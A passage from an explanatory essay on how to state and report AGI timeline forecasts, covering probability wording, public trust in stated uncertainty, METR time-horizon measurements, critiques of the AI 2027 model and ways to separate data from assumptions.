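He adds that many of these experts are themselves very unsure. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AGI soon, yet his 80% interval, the span between his 10% and 90% dates, ran from 2027 to after 2050. Epoch AI collected leading forecasts in 2023, and in every one the 10% and 90% dates were at least 50 years apart. This argument does not apply to Amodei, whose "almost certainly" implies a low probability for any date after 2030.

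A forecast that covers a broad range of dates can also end some arguments. Ord points out that people who are worried or excited about AI talk about the next few years because so much would change if AI came that soon. More cautious people talk about later dates because those are more likely. In the invented forecast, AGI has a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 64% chance of arriving later or never. Two people who accept this forecast could seem to disagree if each cited only one of those numbers.

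Disagreement should widen a forecast more when the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge. A researcher who has spent months with an unreleased system may have good reason to discount the views of people who haven't seen it. If everyone follows Ord's advice, forecasts will also move closer together, and readers will no longer be able to tell what each forecaster concluded from her own evidence. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing two sets of figures, one from her own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account.

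An interval as wide as Ord's, from 3 to 100 years, may sound like a refusal to answer. He accepts that "no idea when it will happen" undersells such a forecast, but he thinks the phrase summarizes it much better than a single number of years does.

### Plans for an uncertain date

Ord warns ministers against using wide uncertainty to justify picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. He doesn't think ministers can wait for the experts to agree either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are already happening, when only crude emergency measures would be left.

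He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He suspects that people already working on AI safety have the opposite problem and may be betting on early arrival rather than just insuring against it. If transformative AI comes in 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make much better chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans for that world should not depend on who runs which company today.

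The probabilities matter most for long projects. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless once AI had arrived, it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Under the invented forecast, a project that starts in January 2027 and produces results at the end of 2031 has a 52% chance of being too late, compared with 10% for a project that produces results after one year. The longer project therefore has to be worth about 1.9 times as much (0.90 ÷ 0.48) to be the better choice.

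A longer project may be worth choosing despite the risk that AI gets there first. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which Ord said that a loss of 20% or even 50% is easily outweighed if the longer project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He thinks people avoid such projects because they dread feeling like a "chump" if AI does get there first, but that this feeling wouldn't make the decision wrong. He wants the work as a whole to cover every plausible period, with each person specialising in what they are well placed to do.

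The main objection is that, even if the distribution is broad, an hour of work aimed at early arrival might achieve more than one aimed at later arrival. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, the world will look much as it does now, and concrete plans will be easier to make. Ord grants these advantages. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of each scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario happened.

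In the invented forecast, arrival by the end of 2029 has a 36% chance and all other outcomes together have 64%. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore the better choice if its leverage is more than 1.8 times (64 ÷ 36) that of work aimed at the other outcomes. Two people with identical timelines could make opposite plans because one puts the leverage ratio at 3 and the other at 1. This calculation treats every hour of work as equally useful, but the first hundred people on a problem usually achieve more than the next hundred, which favours Ord's mixed portfolio even when the ratio is high.

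Another objection is that the event is too vague. Besides a possible takeover and a doubled pace of progress, Ord mentions half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, or "something like that". These could happen many years apart, so his interval may be wide partly because it is unclear which event he means, and more evidence about AI would not reduce that uncertainty. He chose this threshold because he wants to know the date by which plans must have produced results, and it serves that purpose.

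### Words that stand for numbers

Many forecasts reach the public in words such as "likely" or "could". Intelligence agencies learned long ago that such words convey probability badly. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an officer who briefed his superiors on a newly photographed airfield. The officer gave its exact position and runway length, and said it was "almost certainly" military. He added that it was "possible" the country would turn it into a strategic base, a statement that would be true at almost any probability.

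Kent helped run the CIA office that wrote national estimates. In March 1951 the office described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which Kent then asked members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the phrase, what odds they had meant, and heard figures from 20% to 80%.

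A later CIA survey by David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Wark includes "may" and "could" among the words that express odds only indirectly. Tom's Guide used "could" to describe Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI.

Two well-known scales are meant to fix the meanings of probability words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets one for US intelligence analysts in *ICD 203*. The other comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

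| US intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | Over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | Over 90% |
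| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | Over 99% |

The scales define several of the same words differently. The invented forecaster gives AGI a 36% chance by the end of 2029. An intelligence analyst would call that "unlikely", and an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A forecaster who uses either scale has to say which one and rely on readers to look it up.

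### How readers understood the IPCC's words

Looking up what a probability term means helps only a little. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had intended, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could click to open the IPCC's table at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

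Without numbers in the sentence, a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the IPCC defines it as more than 90%. Their median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC defines it as less than 10%. People with access to the table of definitions did slightly better, but only 13.5% of the ranges they gave fitted the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1% for people without it. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41% and the median reading of "very unlikely" to 17%.

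Clumsy sentences may partly explain the result for "very unlikely". One stated that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who lost track of the negatives could easily answer with a high number. But people also misread "very likely", where the sentences had no such complication.

Budescu later led a much larger study, summarised in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Almost 11,000 people in 25 samples read eight IPCC sentences in 17 languages, and in every sample they took the probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers understood the terms correctly from the words alone, and 40% did when the numbers appeared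 beside them.

Even with the answer in front of them, 60% of people still got it wrong. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some may have let their own opinions about the climate affect their estimates, although they had been told not to. Readers are at least as likely to do this with AGI forecasts. A reader who thinks AGI is science fiction may see "likely (76%) by 2040" and decide that the forecaster can't mean it.

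N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, didn't want to change the existing terms. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and raised no serious objection. But people who misread a word usually don't know it, a problem Budescu calls "an illusion of communication". The lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms.

He recommends putting a numerical range after every term and changing the ranges to better match how people already use the words. When he and his colleagues based a scale on ordinary usage, readers' interpretations matched it about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's scale. Keeping the word beside the number is still useful because some people understand words more easily. The invented forecaster might write "AGI is unlikely (about 24%) by the end of 2028 and likely (about 76%) by the end of 2040".

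### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters may fear that giving a wide range will make them look ignorant. Scientists and journalists have the same fear about reporting uncertainty in ordinary statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether this fear is justified.

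In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. In place of the range, the last group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report was almost the same with the range as without it (4.58 and 4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the vague sentence.

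The researchers then pooled their four online experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21, several times as much as the range did. Perhaps readers who learn only that a figure might be wrong imagine a bigger error than the real one.

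The fourth experiment repeated the test on a national sample, with hypotheses registered in advance. It used statistics on migration, an issue that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but stated uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. That is encouraging for AGI forecasts, whose readers also tend to have made up their minds.

In the fifth experiment, in October 2019, the researchers changed a live article on the BBC News website. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations. Their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly.

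AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That conclusion is a little hasty for AGI dates, because these experiments were about facts that statisticians could in principle establish, such as last summer's unemployment rate. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish such facts from future events. Most of the ranges were also narrow. Readers might find a forecast of 2027 to 2100 useless even if they thought it honest.

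One experiment used a very wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000, around an estimated fall in unemployment of 116,000. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when people saw the central figure and the range together, but it did when they saw the range alone. If the same holds for forecasts, "even odds by 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2100" will keep readers' trust better than "some time between 2027 and 2100".

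Later work appears to agree. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, describe a growing body of research indicating that being open about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility. They studied the question during the COVID-19 pandemic in an international experiment with 10,519 people. A direct test with AGI dates would be cheap, since it needs only one forecast in several wordings and a few hundred readers for each.

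### The charge of false precision

Many people object to numerical probabilities because a figure such as a 24% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 may make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor have made a similar argument about the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, which leaves only personal judgement expressed as a number.

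Part of this applies to arrival dates. Forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to count, and no theory predicts how capable a system must be to qualify. But they have measured trends to work from, even if they disagree about where the trends lead. A forecast for the end of 2027 can soon be checked, whereas extinction forecasts provide far less feedback.

The usual reply is that a vague word hides the same guess. Writing "serious possibility" instead of a number did not make Kent's colleagues better informed about Yugoslavia, and it hid the fact that one of them meant 20% and another 80%.

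Budescu and colleagues make a stronger version of this reply. The IPCC chose words partly because its authors disagreed, and a loose term could cover the range of their views. But they suspect that in many cases readers' interpretations vary more than the authors' opinions did, in which case the word adds error to the original uncertainty. Suppose the invented forecaster would accept any figure from 15% to 35% for the end of 2028. If she writes "unlikely", a reader who knows the IPCC scale will think of 0% to 33%, and one who knows the intelligence scale will think of 20% to 45%. She would do better to write "15–35%".

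Budescu and colleagues also take the objection seriously, and propose that the precision of a statement should match the precision of the evidence. A forecaster can check this by changing her inputs a little. Suppose the invented forecaster can't say whether the probability for 2028 should be 14% or 10%, and moves those four percentage points to 2032–2040. Her modal year then changes from 2028 to 2029, and her median moves from September 2031 to August 2032, while her 90% date stays the same. She can say "even odds by 2031 or 2032", but giving the month of her median would be false precision. So would giving a separate probability for 2036, since she spread the 24% evenly only because she had no view about the individual years.

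A single date is the most falsely precise kind of forecast, though it may look more modest than a table of percentages. "AGI in 2031" leaves out the 45% chance that AGI arrives earlier and the 48% chance that it arrives later or never.

Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that people repeat numbers without their caveats. An official who copies "45% by 2030" into a cost-benefit calculation may not know that it was one person's judgement. The forecaster can reduce this risk by giving the number and its source in the same sentence: "My own judgement, not the output of a model, is roughly 45% by the end of 2030, and I would not argue with 30% or 60%." She can also name indicators that would change how uncertain she is, as ODNI asks analysts to do. If her range is as wide as 5% to 90%, she should publish that too, because anyone about to rely on her forecast needs to know it.

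## Separate measurements from contested assumptions

A forecaster's probabilities for each date show what she believes, but readers who disagree also need to know which part of her reasoning to dispute. Most AGI forecasts mix five kinds of claims, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Layer | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured data | An AI succeeds half the time on test tasks that take a person 12 hours | Repeat tests, more tasks, checks on the statistics |
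| Choice of trend | That length will keep doubling every four months | The fit to past data, and reasons to expect a speed-up or slowdown |
| Link from tests to real work | An AI that can do year-long test tasks can replace a company's engineers | Success rates on real projects |
| Conditions about policy and investment | Spending keeps rising and no government stops large training runs | Budgets, laws, pauses by companies |
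| Value judgements | Governments should restrict AI now | No measurement settles it, though facts about costs and benefits matter |

People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about the assumptions needed to forecast AGI from it. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which few forecasters dispute. But nobody has measured how much computing power AGI needs. An influential 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide, and modest changes to its biological estimates could move its forecast date for AGI by decades.

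Disagreements about values are easy to mistake for disagreements about dates. A government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still want different policies, because they weigh security against innovation differently. If their forecasts differ, one way to test whether that explains their policy disagreement is to ask each what they would recommend if the other's date were correct. If neither recommendation changes, a better forecast won't resolve the disagreement.

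### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts of automated coding start from METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the best individual piece of evidence on the subject. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. To get each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it while being timed and averages the times of successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

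AIs usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its odds of success are even), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. If a headline leaves out the success rate, readers can therefore overestimate the length of tasks an AI does dependably by a factor of about ten.

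A 50% horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

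### How precise the measurement is

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The task suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

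METR's estimates also depend on how it analyses the results. Some of the tasks are public, so they could have been in a model's training data. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, but excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours. In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

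The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. The critical post *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best AIs made their progress in 2025 on tasks of one to four hours, and that METR's original suite had only 14 such tasks. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and the new figures were generally within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals are wide, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

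The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If METR overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the time they take to double would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous author who had AI write nearly all the code, could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change.

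Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In Lee's figures, the best models' horizons rose through most of this easy range between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes). Horizons have grown faster since then, on harder tasks, so the easy range does not explain the faster growth.

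### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, one line of arithmetic gives the date at which it reaches a threshold:

months to threshold = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The log2 term counts doublings. Going from 1 hour to 8 hours takes three doublings, or 12 months if each takes four.

Suppose the best AI in May 2026 has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and a company could replace its software engineers once the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. The horizon would have to double 9.3 times. A forecaster who thinks the threshold is three working years, or 6,000 hours, would conclude that it has to double 10.9 times.

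| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
| 6,000 hours | 44 months (January 2030) | 76 months (September 2032) |

The forecast date depends most on the doubling time. Changing it from four months to seven adds 28 months to the 2,000-hour forecast, while tripling the required horizon adds only 6 months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. At the faster rate, the required horizon would have to rise about 128-fold, to more than a century of work, to delay the date by 28 months. An error of a factor of two in the present horizon, in either direction, shifts the date by only one doubling time.

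Both doubling times come from real data. One of METR's researchers still considers the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, among METR's most important results. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 figures, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can raise that share quickly while it is small, but the share can't exceed 100%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's November report on Anthropic found no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that finding. Past measurements can't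 show which rate will hold until 2029, so a forecaster should give results for both.

The AI Futures Project's early 2026 update shows why the layers are worth separating. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because of new METR data. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the worked example, the shorter doubling time brings the 6,000-hour date forward by 16 months, and the lower requirement by another 6. His actual median, from a fuller model, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone less impressed by Opus 4.6 could accept the new doubling time and keep the old requirement.

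### Reliability and messy work

A company might not replace its engineers with an AI that fails one time in five. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. On a curve with β of 1, the 98% horizon is about a twelfth of the 80% horizon, so requiring 98% would add 14 months to the forecast at the faster doubling time and 25 at the slower one. But current tests can't check this part of the curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and even a few faulty tasks would make a perfect AI appear to fail.

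Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. That gap would add 21 to 27 months at the faster doubling time, almost as much as switching to the slower doubling time. Even METR's software tasks are tidier than most software jobs, because they have clear instructions and automatic marking and require no knowledge of a company's existing code or conversations with colleagues. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour" task might take an experienced employee much less.

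METR tried to narrow this gap in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its results on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests included much longer tasks and some that required judgement. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train an AI on millions of coding problems that a computer marks immediately, but they have no quick way to mark a choice of research direction.

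Results from real work are better evidence for this layer than any test. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours in OpenAI's research, a quarter of Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tests eight months earlier. If the gap persists, it adds at least two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, to timelines based on those tests. The average also combines very different success rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

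But the same data also show fast growth. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a better rate than they achieved on tasks half as long in March. At those success rates, the length of real tasks they could do more than doubled in seven months. The slow growth Naam found inside OpenAI was at an 80% success rate. Both findings could be right, because an agent may sometimes succeed at long tasks well before it can do short ones reliably. If a forecaster says which success rate an employer would need, readers will know which of these trends to watch.

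### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. A good argument against this is that an AGI could presumably finish a task of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, but doubling at a constant rate never produces an infinite horizon. METR accepts the argument but has little data on how much growth would speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

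The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, before counting any help from AI in AI research. In that case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

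In the worked example, the accelerating curve reaches 2,000 hours in 25 months, compared with 37 months at a constant four-month doubling time. It also makes the date depend little on the present measurement. If today's horizon were 11 seconds instead of 3.1 hours, the date would be 40 months later with constant doubling but only 10 months later on the accelerating curve.

In 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that it had very little empirical validation, and that its accelerating curve had none and was an arbitrary choice. The modellers had also used their judgement to estimate when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks, when they could have used the curve they had fitted to past scores. A graph they had posted on social media did not match the model's output.

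Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that the graph did not closely represent a typical run of the model in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, and apologised. The version of the model then online gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He dropped one argument for accelerating growth, agreed that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary", and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He first doubted that the critique would significantly change the group's overall median, but later added that it plausibly might.

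Lifland defended modeling things for which no data exist, because he did not think anyone could forecast AGI by extending measured trends alone. Without accelerating growth, he said, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell significantly but was still above 10%. He considered the model the least bad available and challenged others to do better.

Another reader complained that the authors had tuned the technical details to match their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and agreed that so many adjustable settings were a reason to distrust the forecast. But the authors had also changed their minds in response to the model. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, to 2028, in significant part because of it.

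titotal was right about the curve. Its shape was a judgement, and drawing it beside real data made it look like a measurement. METR's tests of different curves also count against it. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, the kind that reaches infinity by a fixed date. But that can't rule out acceleration later, and a forecaster who assumes steady doubling for another decade is also making a judgement. The authors could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing the results of steady and accelerating growth side by side, with the probability they gave to each.

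### RAND's three contested questions

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same chart. Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes, which are questions on which a different answer would change a person's forecast.

One contested assumption is that AI companies can reach AGI by giving today's methods more computing power and data. AI has improved predictably as these inputs have grown by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has a principled reason to expect this to stop at any particular size. The same approach has also produced competence in coding, mathematics and medicine, which suggests that models are learning something general. However, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan, and more text might not fix either problem. High-quality public text may also run out between 2026 and 2032, and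 nobody knows whether AI-generated data can fully replace it. Some sceptics also doubt that current AI could invent the missing methods. If they're right, progress would have to wait for human breakthroughs.

Both sides expect higher benchmark scores, so those scores won't settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and complete long chains of steps. Sceptics should expect these abilities to stay unreliable despite the extra spending. There is no good test of these abilities yet, because it would have to distinguish real generalisation from clever use of similar examples.

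People also disagree about how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. The speed affects when mass job losses would happen, for example, but has little effect on when the first AGI exists. Those who expect it to spread quickly argue that an AGI, unlike an electric motor, could adapt to each company, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, and that competition would push reluctant firms to adopt it. Those who expect it to spread slowly reply that regulators, courts and unions won't move faster just because the software is more capable, and that physical work needs robots and factories that take years to build.

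Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but worse work on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study in Denmark found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. These studies predate the AI systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how useful those systems are. But the programmers' mistake is a good reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

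This crux may be the hardest to settle gradually. Weak productivity growth might mean that AI spreads slowly, or only that it is at an early stage, as electricity once was. Sarma and colleagues think people may have to wait for far more capable systems and see how they cope with real obstacles.

The last crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a gradual transition in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then enormously, so people will see the effects and have time to prepare. Even this transition would be fast by historical standards, with the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

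Some people expect a rapid transition because AI able to do AI research would produce better AI researchers, which would produce still better ones. Years of progress could then take months, and could happen inside one company before outsiders noticed. Other people expect bottlenecks to prevent this, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need chips and data that intelligence alone can't supply. On this view, a decade or more could separate the full automation of AI research from AI that is far better than people at almost everything.

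The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI does. Observers would need to see both that share rise and progress accelerate, because companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. Most of the data belongs to the companies, so Sarma and colleagues want them to share it with regulators or independent evaluators. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to publish such indicators, and has begun to release some of its own.

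### The opposite error, multiplying many steps

AGI can look inevitable when a forecaster lets one trend stand for everything that has to happen, and almost impossible when the forecaster lists each requirement. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The table combines their five possible disruptions into one row and adds estimates for an invented reader who is more optimistic about the technology.

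| What has to happen by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Invented reader |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 80% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 50% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 80% |
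| No regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression prevents it | 38% | 38% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **8%** |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that theirs were. Critics objected that the numbers were still too low. For the step about chips, we assume that researchers have already invented the algorithms, that AI learns faster than people and runs cheaply, and that robots are plentiful. Investors would then have an enormous incentive to build chip factories, and AI could help design them. That world is hard to imagine vividly enough, so people tend to give each step the probability it seems to have today.

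Small errors of this kind multiply. A forecaster who gives each of ten steps a 60% chance when the right figure is 80% gets 0.6% instead of 11%. The invented reader is just as worried about disruptions and doesn't consider any of the technical steps certain, but her answer is 19 times higher.

Long lists of steps are still useful because a forecaster who leaves out a step, such as the cost of running AI, has in effect given it a 100% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast a very demanding event, so even if they were right, AI could automate AI research by 2043 without any robots. A forecaster who uses this method should write down an overall probability before she starts multiplying. If she wrote 20% and the steps multiply to 0.4%, she should recheck each number by imagining in detail a world where all the earlier steps have happened.

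### A template for separating the parts

An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view, after she has adjusted a model's output for factors the model omits and for other people's opinions. If she publishes only this forecast, readers can't tell how much of it came from data. In this invented example, she forecasts the Automated Coder from the same starting point as before.

| Part | What the forecaster writes |
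|---|---|
| Model output | "The 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubles every 5 months, it reaches 2,000 hours in April 2030. At 4 months the date is June 2029, and at 7 months it is October 2031." |
| Adjustments | "I add 10 months because real work is messier than the tests, and subtract 7 because I expect AI to speed up AI research. Both are my judgement. This gives a median of July 2030." |
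| Conditions | "This assumes that investment keeps growing and that no pause lasts more than three months. I give that an 80% chance. Otherwise, I put the chance of an Automated Coder by July 2030 at 20%." |
| Final view | "My own reasoning gives 44% by July 2030. Most forecasters I trust expect it later, so I lower that to 40%. I also give 10% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2040." |

The 44% is an average of two probabilities, 50% and 20%, weighted by the 80% and 20% chances that each applies (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%). A critic who expects a seven-month doubling can enter that in the first row and see how the later rows change. If the forecaster also wants governments to act, she should say so in a separate paragraph, so that people who oppose her policy can still use her forecast.

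## Report surveys, crowd forecasts and other people's dates accurately

Most readers see a journalist's summary of a forecast rather than the forecaster's own figures, and the summary is often one sentence with one year in it. That sentence can be wrong even when every number in it is real, because the writer has dropped a condition, changed the event or compared two different kinds of date. Surveys are even harder to report accurately, because the headline year may be one that no respondent gave.

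### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2023. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the latest figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

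| Answers collected | People invited | Replies | Year when HLMI reaches 50% | Year when FAOL reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | Authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
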